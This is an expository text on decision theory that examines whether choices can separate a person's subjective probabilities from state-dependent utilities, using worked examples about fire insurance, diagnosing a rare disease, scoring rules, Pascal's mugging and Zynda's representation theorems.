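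A pound after a fire is worth the same to Ruth in both packages, so she must think a fire twice as likely under A as under B. By the same reasoning, she thinks a year without a fire 90/95 times as likely under A as under B. If p is the probability of a fire under B, then 1 − 2p = (90/95)(1 − p), which gives p = 0.05. The observer can work this out without comparing a pound after a fire with a pound in an ordinary year.

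This still works if the repair is a nuisance, because the nuisance makes every package with the repair worse by the same amount and drops out when the observer changes the payments. But if the repair is expensive, Ruth will have less money left, and each remaining pound may be worth more to her. Karni (2013), in *Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes*, extends his theory to allow actions to affect a person's attitude to risk, an extension he considers essential when the actions cost money.

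Two equations are enough because there are only two states. Suppose Ruth distinguishes small fires, with a probability of 0.06, from large ones, with a probability of 0.04, and the repair halves both. An observer can halve the probability of a small fire and multiply that of a large one by 1.75. This gives 0.03 and 0.07 without the repair, and 0.015 and 0.035 with it, so the totals are still 0.10 and 0.05. The observer can tell from Ruth's choices how likely she thinks a fire is, but not how likely she thinks a fire is to be large. To find that out, the observer would need Ruth to have another precaution available, such as a smoke alarm that stops many small fires from becoming large. Baccelli proves that it is enough for the agent to have as many probability distributions to choose from as there are states, provided that none is a weighted combination of the others.

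A mistake about Ruth's beliefs could be expensive. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory And The Representation Of Beliefs*, warns that ascribing probabilities to people that are not their beliefs can do harm. Suppose a fire would cost Ruth £10,000 that her policy doesn't cover, and she cares about a fire only for that reason. The repair is worth 0.05 × 10,000 = £500 to her. An insurer who thinks she gives a fire a probability of 0.5, and that the repair would halve it, will calculate that the repair raises her expected utility by 0.25 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 500 units. But he will also think that each pound she spends on it reduces her expected utility by 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.4 units, so he will expect her to pay no more than £357. If the repair costs £400, he may offer her a discount to encourage her to make a repair she would have made anyway.

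### Is influence necessary?

In Drèze's own model, the observer sees only the bets. One of his examples is an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target. If he stands to win $100 by missing, he may miss on purpose, so his bets reflect what he can do as well as what he expects.

Suppose Ruth doesn't need the repair, because she can cut the probability of a fire from 0.10 to 0.05 by unplugging an old heater every night, which costs nothing and nobody sees. As long as a fire would leave her worse off, she will unplug the heater, so she will pay only 5p for a pound of cover. Once she has so much cover that she would gain from a fire, she will leave it plugged in and pay 10p for a pound of cover.

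These two prices aren't enough to work out her probabilities, because each also depends on what a pound is worth to her in the two states. The observer also needs to know the amount of cover at which the price changes, where a fire and a year without one are equally good for Ruth. If someone promises her £1,000 for a year without a fire, she will need another £1,000 of cover to make the two equally good again, so a pound must be worth the same to her in both states. If a pound were worth 0.2 after a fire and 1.8 otherwise, she would need another £9,000 of cover.

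In 2004, Drèze and Aldo Rustichini concluded that choices can separate probabilities from state-dependent utilities only to the extent that the agent can influence the states. Drèze had already written that an event has a precisely defined subjective probability "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". Baccelli disagrees, because people who don't maximise expected utility can reveal the same information even when they can't influence the states.

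Ruth's neighbour Colin has no control over the risk to his house. He can't settle on one probability for a fire but considers anything from 0.05 to 0.10 reasonable. He judges each policy by whichever of these probabilities makes it look worst, a rule decision theorists call *maxmin expected utility*. As long as a fire would leave him worse off, the worst probability is 0.10, so he will pay up to 10p for an extra pound of cover. Once he has enough cover to gain from a fire, the worst probability is 0.05, so he will pay only up to 5p.

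| Price of a pound of cover | While a fire would be a loss | Once a fire would be a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who can unplug the heater | 5p | 10p |
| Colin, who can do nothing | 10p | 5p |

Like Ruth, Colin uses different probabilities for different policies, though for another reason. Any rescaling must therefore keep the probabilities summing to 1 for both 0.05 and 0.10, so k and m must again both be 1. Baccelli adds that Drèze's model doesn't require influence either. An optimist who judged every policy by the most favourable probability between 0.05 and 0.10 would pay what Ruth pays, even if he had no heater to unplug.

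This refutes the claim that influence is necessary in general, and Baccelli himself had argued in 2015 that without influence an observer must look beyond choices. But it doesn't help with Mr Smith, who maximises expected utility with a single probability. Baccelli accepts that the problem remains unsolvable for such people if they can't influence the event. Even for Colin, the range from 0.05 to 0.10 may reflect how little he knows about fires, how much he dislikes not knowing, or both. The observer has found a unique pair of numbers, but they may still mix Colin's beliefs with his other attitudes.

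### If the precaution changes what money is worth

Both solutions assume that what a pound is worth to someone in a given state doesn't depend on which act she chose. Without this assumption, rescaling is possible again. The table shows how an observer could still hold that Ruth gives a fire a probability of 0.5, even after seeing all her choices about the wiring.

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
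| Probability without the repair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of a pound | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability with the repair | 0.321 | 0.679 |
| Value of a pound | 0.156 | 1.4 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.95 |

On this description, the repair cuts the probability of a fire from 0.5 to about 0.32 and makes every pound worth two ninths less to Ruth, whether or not there is a fire. It is hard to see why new wiring would do that. Baccelli doubts that such utilities have any clear interpretation, but he insists on stating the assumption that rules them out, because the problem is hopeless without it.

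However, it is quite natural for utility to depend to some extent on the act. If Ruth refuses the repair and the house burns down, she may feel so guilty that money means little to her. A manager can make high profits more likely by working harder, but the work itself is unpleasant. Baccelli shows that the effects of such effort on probability and utility can cancel out exactly, so that the agent seems to have no influence at all. In his example, an act pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states. An agent with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, whose utility equals the payment, values it at 9.8 + 15 + 0.2 = 25. Another agent has made the best state more likely, so her probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, but her utility for a payment x is now only √x. Her expected utility is (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, which equals √25, so she also values the act as much as a certain payment of 25.

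If the same happens with every act, the second agent's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms. An observer can't tell that she has any influence, and her bets allow as much rescaling as Anna's. Drèze and Karni both knew that influence may not be enough when some actions are more burdensome for the agent than others. Baccelli adds that such an agent can look exactly like one of Savage's agents.

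This shows that influence is not sufficient by itself, so we can't infer a probability from choices without assuming something about utilities. But I think it goes too far to call the solution worthless for that reason.

Savage has to assume that a pound is worth the same to Ruth after a fire as in an ordinary year, which is often false. Drèze only has to assume that a pound after a fire is worth the same to her whether or not she repaired the wiring. An observer who knows what the repair costs and how Ruth would feel about having refused it will often have good reason to accept Drèze's assumption.

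### Imagined fires

When nobody can influence the event, an interviewer can ask about lotteries that determine whether it happens as well as what the prize is. Suppose he asks Ruth to imagine two lotteries, each with an even chance that her house burns down. One also pays her £900 if it burns, and the other pays her £100 if it doesn't. Since the chance of a fire is fixed in both lotteries, her opinion of her wiring shouldn't affect her answer. If she is indifferent between them, a pound is worth a ninth as much to her after a fire as it is otherwise. If she is indifferent only when both prizes are £100, a pound is worth the same to her whether or not the house burns.

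The interviewer then goes back to her real insurance choices, which gave products of 0.1 and 0.9. If a pound is worth the same in both states, the probability of a fire is 0.1. If it is worth a ninth as much after a fire, the probability is 0.5.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) developed a theory of this kind in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*. They require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with the preferences she would have under one hypothetical probability distribution over the states. Karni and Mongin (2000) point out in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* that the choice of this distribution is arbitrary, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique probability. The equations for the repair help to explain why. If all the imagined lotteries give a fire an even chance, an observer can claim that Ruth is imagining some other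 chance, and rescale her utilities to fit. If she also compares them with lotteries in which the chance of a fire is a quarter, the factors he uses to rescale her utilities must satisfy two sums instead of one, and he can no longer do this. The same would happen if Ruth could actually change the chance of a fire.

Karni and Schmeidler's own system includes such comparisons. In their 2016 version, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, a person has one set of preferences among acts and another among lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state. The two sets of preferences must agree about prizes within any one state. Her probabilities are then unique, at least among the states in which she cares what she gets. Schervish and colleagues also rely on hypothetical lotteries for the theorem in their 1990 paper on the two currencies.

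The method also improves on Savage's treatment of the devastated husband. Suppose a lottery made Mr Smith's wife as likely to die as to live. If he wouldn't care about getting money in the case where she dies, then money has no value to him in that state. His bets can't show how likely he thinks her death is, but the interviewer won't conclude that he thinks it impossible. If he does care about the money in the lottery but is indifferent to real bets on her death, he must think the operation can't fail.

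The main weakness is that nobody can observe these preferences. Baccelli allows that each lottery is possible, unlike the six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. But Ruth can never choose between a certain fire with £100 and a certain year without a fire and no money, because she would have to be sure both that there will be a fire and that there won't. She can choose only with the beliefs she has. Baccelli therefore describes the method as replacing Savage's impossible options with impossible choices. Ruth's answers may also be poor forecasts of how she would feel, and the interviewer can't check them unless there is a fire.

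### The inspector's report

An observer can't tell the two descriptions apart by watching how Ruth's choices change when she receives new evidence. Suppose an inspector will report a fault with probability 0.6 if there is going to be a fire and 0.2 if there isn't. After a report of a fault, the probability of a fire rises from 0.10 to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18) = 0.25 on the first description, and from 0.5 to 0.75 on the rival one. On the rival description, though, a pound is worth 0.2 after a fire and 1.8 otherwise, so multiplying each probability by the value of a pound gives 0.15 for a fire and 0.45 for no fire. Their ratio is one to three, the same as the ratio of 0.25 to 0.75 on the first description, so Ruth will buy the same policies on either. Karni and Schmeidler note that, in general, two people who start with different probabilities, and utilities that make up for the difference, still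 have the same preferences after both have updated on the same evidence.

Bets on the inspector's report don't distinguish the two descriptions. A ticket that pays £1 if the inspector finds a fault is worth 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 24p to Ruth. On the rival description it is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.8, which is also 24p.

Karni gets further by having the agent rank plans such as "if the inspector finds a fault, repair the wiring and reduce the cover; otherwise, do nothing and keep the policy". He shows that these rankings can determine a unique prior probability and the probabilities the agent would have after each report and each action. But the plans include actions that change the chance of a fire, so the method still depends on the agent's ability to influence that chance.

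In 2019 the economist Jay Lu proposed a method that does not require influence and instead uses how often people make each choice when they have different amounts of information. If the probability of a fire is 0.10, for example, the inspector should report a fault 24% of the time, and if it is 0.5, he should do so 40% of the time. An observer who knows how reliable the inspector is, and sees a large number of householders like Ruth react to a reported fault in 24% of cases, can work back to a probability of 0.10. But this figure comes from how often the inspector actually reports a fault, so it matches Ruth's belief only if she expects such reports about as often as they occur. If she is too pessimistic about her wiring, she thinks a fire is more likely than the observer infers.

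### Asking her

The simplest way to learn how likely Ruth thinks a fire is would be to ask her. The statistician Morris DeGroot built a theory of probability on such judgements, taking "at least as likely as" as a basic notion instead of defining it by preferences. Like Marta in Joyce's theory, Ruth might say that a fire is exactly as likely as a wheel of fortune stopping within a marked tenth of its rim. This gives a probability of 0.10, which doesn't depend on how much she values money.

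One objection to relying on what Ruth says is that she loses nothing by answering wrongly. Economists prefer to infer beliefs from choices partly because, as Baccelli explains, they want the beliefs on which a person is ready to act. Robert Nau, who thinks that true probabilities make sense only as a basic notion, describes the evidence for them as "unsubstantiated verbal reports". He would often do without true probabilities, since the products are enough to predict a great deal of economic behaviour. Paying Ruth for an accurate answer wouldn't make her report a more reliable guide to her beliefs. The payment would depend on whether there was a fire, so it would be another bet, and her best answer would take into account what money was worth to her in each state.

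Yet anyone who accepts answers about imagined lotteries is relying on what people say. Baccelli counts Karni and Schmeidler's later work among the methods that admit verbal reports, and it would be odd to trust what Ruth says about an imagined fire but not what she says about how likely she thinks a real one is. Her reports can also be checked to some extent. If she says that a fire is as likely as not, but pays only 10p for a pound of cover, then money must be worth much less to her after a fire. If she also says that she would need every penny to rebuild, at least one of her statements is wrong, or she is not choosing her insurance by expected utility.

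## Two doctors and a rare disease: what evidence can and cannot separate

We could not tell from the inspector's report how likely Ruth thought a fire was, and a second or third report would not have helped. Two people can differ widely in both their beliefs and their values and still respond to the evidence in the same way, even though the usual distinction, that beliefs respond to evidence and values do not, is roughly true.

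Suppose Dr Hall and Dr Moore see a patient who may have a rare disease. The treatment works but has unpleasant side effects, so a doctor can go wrong either by missing a case or by treating someone who is well. Hall gives the disease odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 0.01, and considers a missed case 50 times as bad as a needless treatment. Moore gives it odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1, and considers a missed case 50/11 (about 4.5) times as bad.

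They order a test. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is the probability of getting it if the patient is sick, divided by the probability of getting it if the patient is well. Bayes' theorem implies that the odds after the result are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A doctor should treat if the new odds, multiplied by how many times worse a missed case is, come to more than 1. For a likelihood ratio L, Hall therefore treats if

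L × (1/99) × 50 > 1,

and Moore treats if

L × (1/9) × (50/11) > 1.

Both conditions reduce to L > 99/50, or 1.98. If the errors of different tests are independent, the doctors can multiply the likelihood ratios, and they still agree after every test.

| Latest result | Its ratio | Combined ratio | Hall's probability | Moore's probability | Both doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% | wait |
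| Blood test positive | 3 | 3 | 2.9% | 25.0% | treat |
| Scan clear | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 14.3% | wait |
| Biopsy positive | 4 | 6 | 5.7% | 40.0% | treat |

With enough evidence, the two probabilities become almost equal. A combined ratio of 10,000 brings Hall to 99.0% and Moore to 99.9%, but they disagree as much as before about how bad a missed case is. Their decisions still don't reveal this disagreement, because Moore's odds remain eleven times Hall's, which exactly offsets it. If the treatment were a dangerous operation, and both doctors considered a needless one 1,000 times worse than before, both would operate only above a ratio of 1,980.

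### Updating and rescaling in either order

The same holds for any number of states and acts. Let p and u be one description of an agent, and let q and v be another, with q(s) = k(s)p(s) and v(x, s) = u(x, s)/k(s). Suppose the agent learns E, which has probability L(s) in state s on both descriptions. By conditionalisation, the new probabilities are

p′(s) = L(s)p(s)/P(E) and q′(s) = L(s)q(s)/Q(E),

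where P(E) and Q(E) are the overall probabilities of E under p and q. Multiplying by the utilities gives

q′(s)v(x, s) = L(s)k(s)p(s)/Q(E) × u(x, s)/k(s) = [P(E)/Q(E)] × p′(s)u(x, s).

The fraction in square brackets is the same in every state, so it multiplies every act's expected utility by the same positive number and leaves the ranking of acts unchanged. The same argument then applies to p′ and q′ when the next piece of evidence arrives.

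Here k is 10 if the patient is sick and 10/11 if the patient is well, so Hall's losses of 50 and 1 become 5 and 1.1 for Moore. Suppose the blood test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. After a positive result, Hall's products of probability and loss are 1.47 and 0.97, and Moore's are 1.25 and 0.825. Both of Moore's products are 0.85 times Hall's.

The saying about beliefs and values rules out some descriptions. An observer could claim that Hall's probability never changes, and that the positive blood test makes her consider a missed case 150 times as bad as a needless treatment instead of 50. This description predicts the same decisions, but the saying rules it out because her values change in response to evidence. If her values must stay fixed, the observer has to rescale by the same factors throughout. He can still choose any factors at the start, so he can't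 tell from a doctor's treatment decisions whether she is like Hall or like Moore.

### Rubin's weights

A *prior* is a probability held before seeing the data, and a *loss* measures how bad each mistake would be. Statisticians usually try to specify the two separately. In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin showed that an agent can satisfy a reasonable set of axioms without having a separate prior and loss. Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, explains that Rubin was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian statistics and made his axioms as weak as possible. He "failed", because the axioms still required the agent to maximise a utility, but they did not also supply a probability.

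Rubin starts from what an agent would choose out of each set of available actions, including random mixtures of them. The agent must choose something from any set of up to three actions, and must not change the choice when somebody removes options that were not chosen. If one of several decision problems is going to come up at random, the agent should decide each of them independently, which Rubin calls the "nature isn't against you" axiom. With two technical conditions, these axioms give the agent a utility Uᵢ for each state i considered by itself, unique apart from its zero and unit. An equivalent of Savage's sure-thing principle then combines these into an overall utility,

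U = Σ wᵢUᵢ,

where the wᵢ are weights that need not be probabilities. Even if the agent has a probability πᵢ for each state, the choices in state i would be the same if Uᵢ were multiplied by any positive number aᵢ. The weight is therefore πᵢaᵢ, and the axioms don't determine how it divides.

Suppose we scale each doctor's utilities so that, in each state, the right decision is one unit better than the wrong one. The weight for "sick" is then 0.5 for both doctors (0.01 × 50 for Hall and 0.1 × 5 for Moore), and the weight for "well" is 0.99 for both (0.99 × 1 for Hall and 0.9 × 1.1 for Moore). The two weights add up to 1.49, so they are not probabilities. Dividing the weight for "well" by the weight for "sick" gives the doctors' common threshold of 1.98.

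Rubin compares an agent who is unsure of the state of the world to a group that has to decide together. Nobody has a general way to compare one person's utility scale with another's. If a group's decisions favour one member, we may not be able to tell whether the group gives her wishes extra weight or her wishes are stronger. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient is sick has to balance the interests of the patient if sick and the patient if well, as if they were two people.

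His axioms assume a roulette wheel for mixing actions, and some critics object that this presupposes probabilities. But even a wheel with known chances does not provide the missing comparison, because it mixes actions without moving any outcome from one state to another.

Rubin concludes that an agent can be a good Bayesian without separating prior from utility. A clinic that only needs to decide whom to treat can use 1.98 alone. But if Hall and Moore are training a colleague who will later see different patients, they need to know whether they disagree about how common the disease is or about how bad it is to miss a case.

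Wechsler contrasts Rubin with de Finetti on whether people know their own priors. For Rubin, someone who satisfies the axioms has a true overall utility but may not know what it is, and calculating it exactly might take an infinitely fast computer that was free to run. De Finetti held that a prior expresses a person's actual belief, so the person must know it. If de Finetti is right, Hall can tell us that her probability is one in a hundred. If Rubin is right, her answer is partly a guess about herself, and it would be wise to check whether a moderate error in it would change the treatment decision.

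### Counting the cases

The doctors can make forecasts that don't depend on how bad a missed case is. Out of a thousand patients like this one, Hall expects 10 to have the disease and Moore expects 100. Suppose a laboratory tests a thousand such patients, including this one, and reveals only that 10 are sick. Hall's forecast was right. Moore's was badly wrong, because if each patient had a one in ten chance of being sick, independently of the others, the total would almost certainly be between 70 and 130.

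If Moore accepts the count, he will give this patient odds of 1 to 99. He still considers a missed case only 50/11 times as bad as a needless treatment, so he will now treat only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 99 × 11/50, or 21.78. Hall's threshold is still 1.98. They will then disagree for the first time about what to do after a positive blood test with a likelihood ratio of 3, because that is enough for Hall to treat but not for Moore.

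This is consistent with the proof, which covers any evidence. To apply the proof to the count, we need states that specify how many patients are sick as well as whether this one is. If Moore rescales Hall's probabilities over those states, he must multiply the odds that this patient is sick by eleven, whatever the total is. Even if he knew that exactly 10 of the thousand patients were sick, he would give this one odds of 1 to 9 of being sick. He would obey conditionalisation and continue to agree with Hall.

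He would, however, break a different rule. If all you know about a patient is that one person in a hundred in their group is sick, you should give that patient a probability of one in a hundred. If he gave each of the thousand patients a probability of 0.1, he would be inconsistent, because those probabilities imply an expected total of 100 cases and he knows there are 10. Giving 0.1 to only one patient would be consistent, but very odd if nothing distinguished that patient from the others. So we can use the count to tell the doctors apart only if they treat known frequencies as a guide to individual cases.

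An observer can also work out the doctors' losses from a case where the chance of disease is known. Suppose the disease is inherited, and a child has it with probability 1/4 if both parents are carriers. Both doctors then start from odds of 1 to 3. Hall treats if the likelihood ratio exceeds 3/50, or 0.06, and Moore if it exceeds 3 × 11/50, or 0.66. If a test gives a ratio of 0.3, Hall treats the child and Moore doesn't. From the two thresholds, the observer can calculate that a missed case is 50 times as bad as a needless treatment for Hall and 50/11 times as bad for Moore. If the same loss ratios apply to the original patient, the doctors' common threshold of 1.98 for that patient gives their original odds of 1 to 99 for Hall and 1 to 9 for Moore.

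Another decision about the same patient, with different stakes, can also separate them. Suppose each doctor must decide in advance whether to reserve an isolation bed. Reserving it wastes £200 if the patient is well, and failing to reserve it costs the hospital £4,000 if the patient is sick. Hall's expected loss is £198 if she reserves the bed and £40 if she doesn't, so she doesn't reserve it. Moore's expected loss is £180 if he reserves it and £400 if he doesn't, so he reserves it.

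This works because the doctors disagree about missed cases and needless treatments but not about the hospital's money. If Moore gave less weight to everything that could happen to a sick patient, including the cost of the bed, he would be like the husband for whom every dollar lost the same share of its value. He would also leave the bed free, and we could not tell him apart from Hall whatever stakes we chose.

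### Paying for honest forecasts

A health authority might pay the doctors for accurate forecasts. It could use a *scoring rule*, which sets the payment according to the probability a doctor reports and what turns out to be the case. Under the quadratic rule, a doctor who reports a probability r might receive £1,000 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if the patient is sick and £1,000 × [1 − r²] if not. Suppose her actual probability is p, and a pound is worth a to her if the patient is sick and b if not. Her expected utility is then greatest when

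r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × (a/b).

If a pound is worth the same to her in both states, her best report is p. But suppose a diagnosis would upset Moore so much that a pound would be worth only an eleventh as much to him. His best report then has odds of (1/9) × (1/11), or 1 to 99, the same as Hall's if she values a pound equally in both states.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), a chapter that goes back to work by Kadane and Robert Winkler, compares three ways to elicit an expert's probability for an event: scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes. In the lottery method, she compares a prize that depends on the event with the same prize in a lottery of known chances. In the promissory note method, she names a price for a note that pays if the event happens. All three methods give her true probability if her utility is proportional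 to money. If it isn't, the lottery method still works as long as she has nothing else to gain or lose from the event (the *no-stakes* condition). Its only outcomes are the prize or nothing, so her attitude to sums in between doesn't matter.

The other two procedures can go wrong even without other stakes. If Moore's utility were the square root of his payment, his best report under the quadratic rule would be about 17% instead of 10%, because he would give up some expected money to avoid a very small payment. Kadane and colleagues show that this error disappears as the payments approach zero.

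Smaller payments don't help if the expert has other stakes. Suppose Hall has £100,000, but would have £25,000 if the patient were sick, because she would owe him compensation for an earlier mistake. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a pound is worth four times as much to her if he is sick. For a tiny payment, her best report is then 3.9% (odds of 4 to 99) instead of 1%, and the lottery would give the same figure.

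In the extreme case, an expert can trade on the event. She will buy or sell contracts until another small bet is worth exactly its market price to her. If somebody then offers her a small payment for her forecast, the report that benefits her most is the market's risk-neutral probability, even if it is far from her own.

### Pascal's mugging

When the stakes are astronomical, people disagree about whether to adjust the probability or the utility. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of simulated people. In a later version, the stranger offers to save them instead. Almost everybody would refuse to pay, but it is not obvious how someone who maximises expected utility can justify refusing.

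The difficulty comes from a common rule for assigning prior probabilities, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each further binary digit needed to describe it. Twenty more digits make it about a million times less probable. But some very large numbers have short descriptions. A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros. If the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives, his offer is negligible only if the hypothesis that he can do so takes more than a googol binary digits to describe, and it takes far fewer. As the offers get larger, the possible benefits grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so the expected utility of paying does not converge to any value.

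Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, considers a remedy suggested by the economist Robin Hanson. Only a few of N people can be in a position to decide what happens to all the others, so the chance that any one person is in that position should be roughly 1/N, which cancels the N lives at stake. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*. He combines it with the complexity penalty so that the expected utilities add up to a finite total.

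The alternative is a bounded utility function. The value of the lives saved then never exceeds some limit, however many the stranger offers to save, so a sufficiently small probability makes the offer worthless.

Suppose Nora applies the penalty and Felix has a bounded utility function. Let N be a googolplex. Nora values N lives N times as highly as one life, but gives the stranger's claim a probability of 10⁻⁶/N. Felix gives it a probability of 10⁻¹², but values any number of lives at no more than a million times the value of one. For both of them, the offer is worth 10⁻⁶ of a life. If a good charity could save a thousandth of a life with their five dollars, both should refuse.

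The stranger now opens a fiery gap in the sky, which both consider a billion times more likely if his claim is true than if it is false. The offer is now worth about a thousand lives to each of them, so both should pay. Nora still gives the claim a probability of only about 1,000/N, while Felix's probability has risen to about one in a thousand. Yudkowsky describes someone who pays for the same reasons as Nora, and admits that he is uneasy about a person paying while giving the claim such a tiny probability.

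The penalty also affects beliefs that have nothing to do with muggers. "Probability penalties are epistemic features", he writes, meaning that they change what we believe as well as what we do. In his example, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy, but they imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, whose existence depends on what we do now. A colleague who applies the penalty has to reject the equations, because no human could take in enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. Felix could accept the equations and value the last trillion descendants less than the first trillion.

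Hanson's argument gives a reason to *believe* that such power is improbable, since people who hold it must be rare. The wish to make expected utilities add up is only a reason to change something in the calculation, and a bounded utility would do just as well without requiring anyone to reject good physics. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* nevertheless describes extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify refusing him. It concedes that penalising large utilities in the prior would still permit some long-shot gambles.

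A small side bet can distinguish Nora from Felix. After the sky opens, the stranger adds that if he can save a googolplex lives, a second moon will appear tomorrow night. A bookmaker offers $10,000 for a $1 stake on the second moon. Felix thinks the chance is about one in a thousand, so the bet is worth about $10 to him and he takes it. Nora thinks there is practically no chance and refuses, although she has just paid the stranger $5.

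The bet has to depend on the claim about the lives, because the person who applies the penalty in Yudkowsky's story readily believes that the stranger has powers from outside our universe and denies only that he will use them to save so many people. The $10,000 must also keep its value if the claim is true. For Felix it does, since his limit applies to enormous numbers of lives and not to ordinary sums of money. If the money lost value in the same proportion as the lives, he would refuse the bet too, and an observer could again describe him as having either Nora's probability or his own.

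Yudkowsky would probably not behave like Nora for long. He says that if the sky really opened, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake, rather than multiply it by a billion and carry on. He accepts that this is logically incoherent, but argues that nobody has the computing power to work out all the consequences of their assumptions in advance. After such a revision he might well bet on the second moon, even though he had just refused to pay the stranger because he thought the claim too improbable.

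## Zynda's agent: is the division a fact about the mind?

We stipulated a definite probability and a definite utility for each of Hall, Moore, Nora and Felix, and asked whether anybody else could discover them. But if two descriptions of a person predict all the same choices, perhaps neither describes her mind. "She thinks it unlikely" might then be only a convenient summary of what she does.

Lyle Zynda (2000) gave this doubt a new form in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. He showed that when an agent's choices fit a probability and a utility, they also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we change the rule for combining beliefs with utilities. The degrees of belief in his example run from 1 to 10.

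Take Anna's bet on the river, which wins £30 in a flood and loses £10 in a dry spring. Where she had a probability p, let her now have a degree of belief b = 9p + 1. An impossible event gets 1, a certain event gets 10, the flood gets 2.8 and the dry spring 8.2. The last two add up to 11, more than certainty, although only one of the two can happen. If she multiplied by her utilities and added as usual, accepting the bet would come to 2.8 × 30 + 8.2 × (−10) = 2, and she would accept. But suppose that in each state she multiplies the utility by her degree of belief and then subtracts the utility once. Accepting now comes to

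(2.8 × 30 − 30) + (8.2 × (−10) + 10) = 54 − 72 = −18,

and declining still comes to 0, so she declines. The result is nine times the −2 of the ordinary calculation. The same is true of every act, since bu − u = 9pu, so no choice could show which calculation is hers.

This changes the scale of belief and the rule. Unlike rescaling between states, it leaves the utilities unchanged, so a pound is worth the same to Anna in a flood as in a dry spring.

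Zynda criticizes an argument for *probabilism*, the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. According to that argument, anyone with rational preferences can be represented as having probabilities, so a rational person's degrees of belief must be probabilities. Zynda replies that this follows only if we take the expected utility framework for granted. Without that assumption, the same preferences also fit an agent whose degrees of belief are not probabilities.

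*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds further examples. In one, Anna's degree of belief is 10 to the power p, and she raises each degree of belief to the power of the utility in that state and multiplies the results. In another, she is cautious. Her degree of belief is the square root of p, but she squares it before acting on the prospect of a better outcome. The value of accepting the bet is then −10, the worse outcome, plus 0.447² × 40 for the chance of ending up 40 better off, which comes to −2. Economists call rules of this kind *rank-dependent utility*.

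| Description of Anna | Flood | Dry | Accepting | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, expected utility | 0.2 | 0.8 | −2 | 0 |
| Zynda's scale from 1 to 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | −18 | 0 |
| Powers of 10, multiplied | 1.58 | 6.31 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Square roots, with caution | 0.447 | 0.894 | −2 | 0 |

### Another scale for the same belief?

In 2008, Alan Hájek, a philosopher who defends probabilism, considered the objection that Zynda's numbers don't rival probabilities because they express the same beliefs on another scale. He gave what he called a "flat-footed" reply, that probabilism is defined by the standard axioms and a measure that doesn't add up in the standard way isn't a probability. The draft calls this reply puzzling because the axioms apply to functions, whereas a belief is a state of a person (probably some pattern of connections in the brain), and the same state might have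 several correct numerical descriptions.

Lengths show how this can be. A 2-metre rod laid end to end with a 3-metre rod makes a length of 5 metres. On a scale that multiplies metres by 9 and adds 1, the rods measure 19 and 28, and together they measure 46, which is 19 + 28 − 1. The rule for combining lengths has changed, although the rods are the same. Laws that mention length must be adjusted too. The force on a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched, so on the new scale we must subtract 1 before working out the force. The subtraction in Zynda's rule likewise removes the 1 that his scale added.

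The draft argues that we can't dismiss rescaling between states as another change of scale, because a change of scale must convert each old number into one new number. Zynda's scale does this: it turns a probability of 0.2 into 2.8 whatever the event is, and leaves utilities alone. But when we rescaled Anna's probabilities to one half each, the utility of £10, which had been 10 in both states, became 4 in a flood and 16 in a dry spring, so one old number became two new ones. The rescaled Anna therefore has a different psychology, in which the value of money depends on whether the river floods.

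The case of the cautious Anna is less clear. If we read the square roots as her beliefs, she has an attitude to risk that the original Anna lacks. The draft can also be read as treating her square roots and her caution as two parts of what the original description measured with a single number, p, but then the square roots alone are only part of what p stood for.

This is a convincing answer to Zynda's example, but it doesn't help the neighbour who offers Anna the bet, because the test can show that two descriptions differ but not which one is true of her. It also assumes that a description of an agent is meant to capture something about her mind beyond her preferences, which constructivists deny. They regard every row of the table, and every rescaling, as only a description of the same preferences.

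Zynda suggested a compromise, which others have called weak realism. If several numerical descriptions fit an agent's preferences, we should treat as real at most the features they share. He thought these would include the agent's ranking of events by confidence, but not the ratios between her degrees of belief, which would make degree of belief "a purely ordinal notion".

This compromise has two problems. First, metres and the odd scale don't share ordinary addition, yet the fact that two rods together are as long as a third is as real as any fact about length. Second, the compromise doesn't preserve even the order of the probabilities. If any description that reproduces Anna's preferences counts, so does the one on which she gives the flood a probability of 0.8 and has little use for money if the flood comes. This reverses her ranking of the two states. The shared features would then include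 little more than which events make any difference to her choices.

### What beliefs do besides guiding choices

Zynda combines his compromise with a view he takes from Patrick Maher, who wrote in 1993 that attributions of probability and utility are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this *interpretivist* view, Anna's probability for a flood is 0.2 if the interpretation that makes the best sense of her preferences includes that number, so nobody has to find a hidden quantity in her head. An interpretivist can also say that we use probabilities instead of Zynda's scale because the arithmetic is simpler. If two interpretations make equally good sense of all her preferences, no further fact could make either one wrong.

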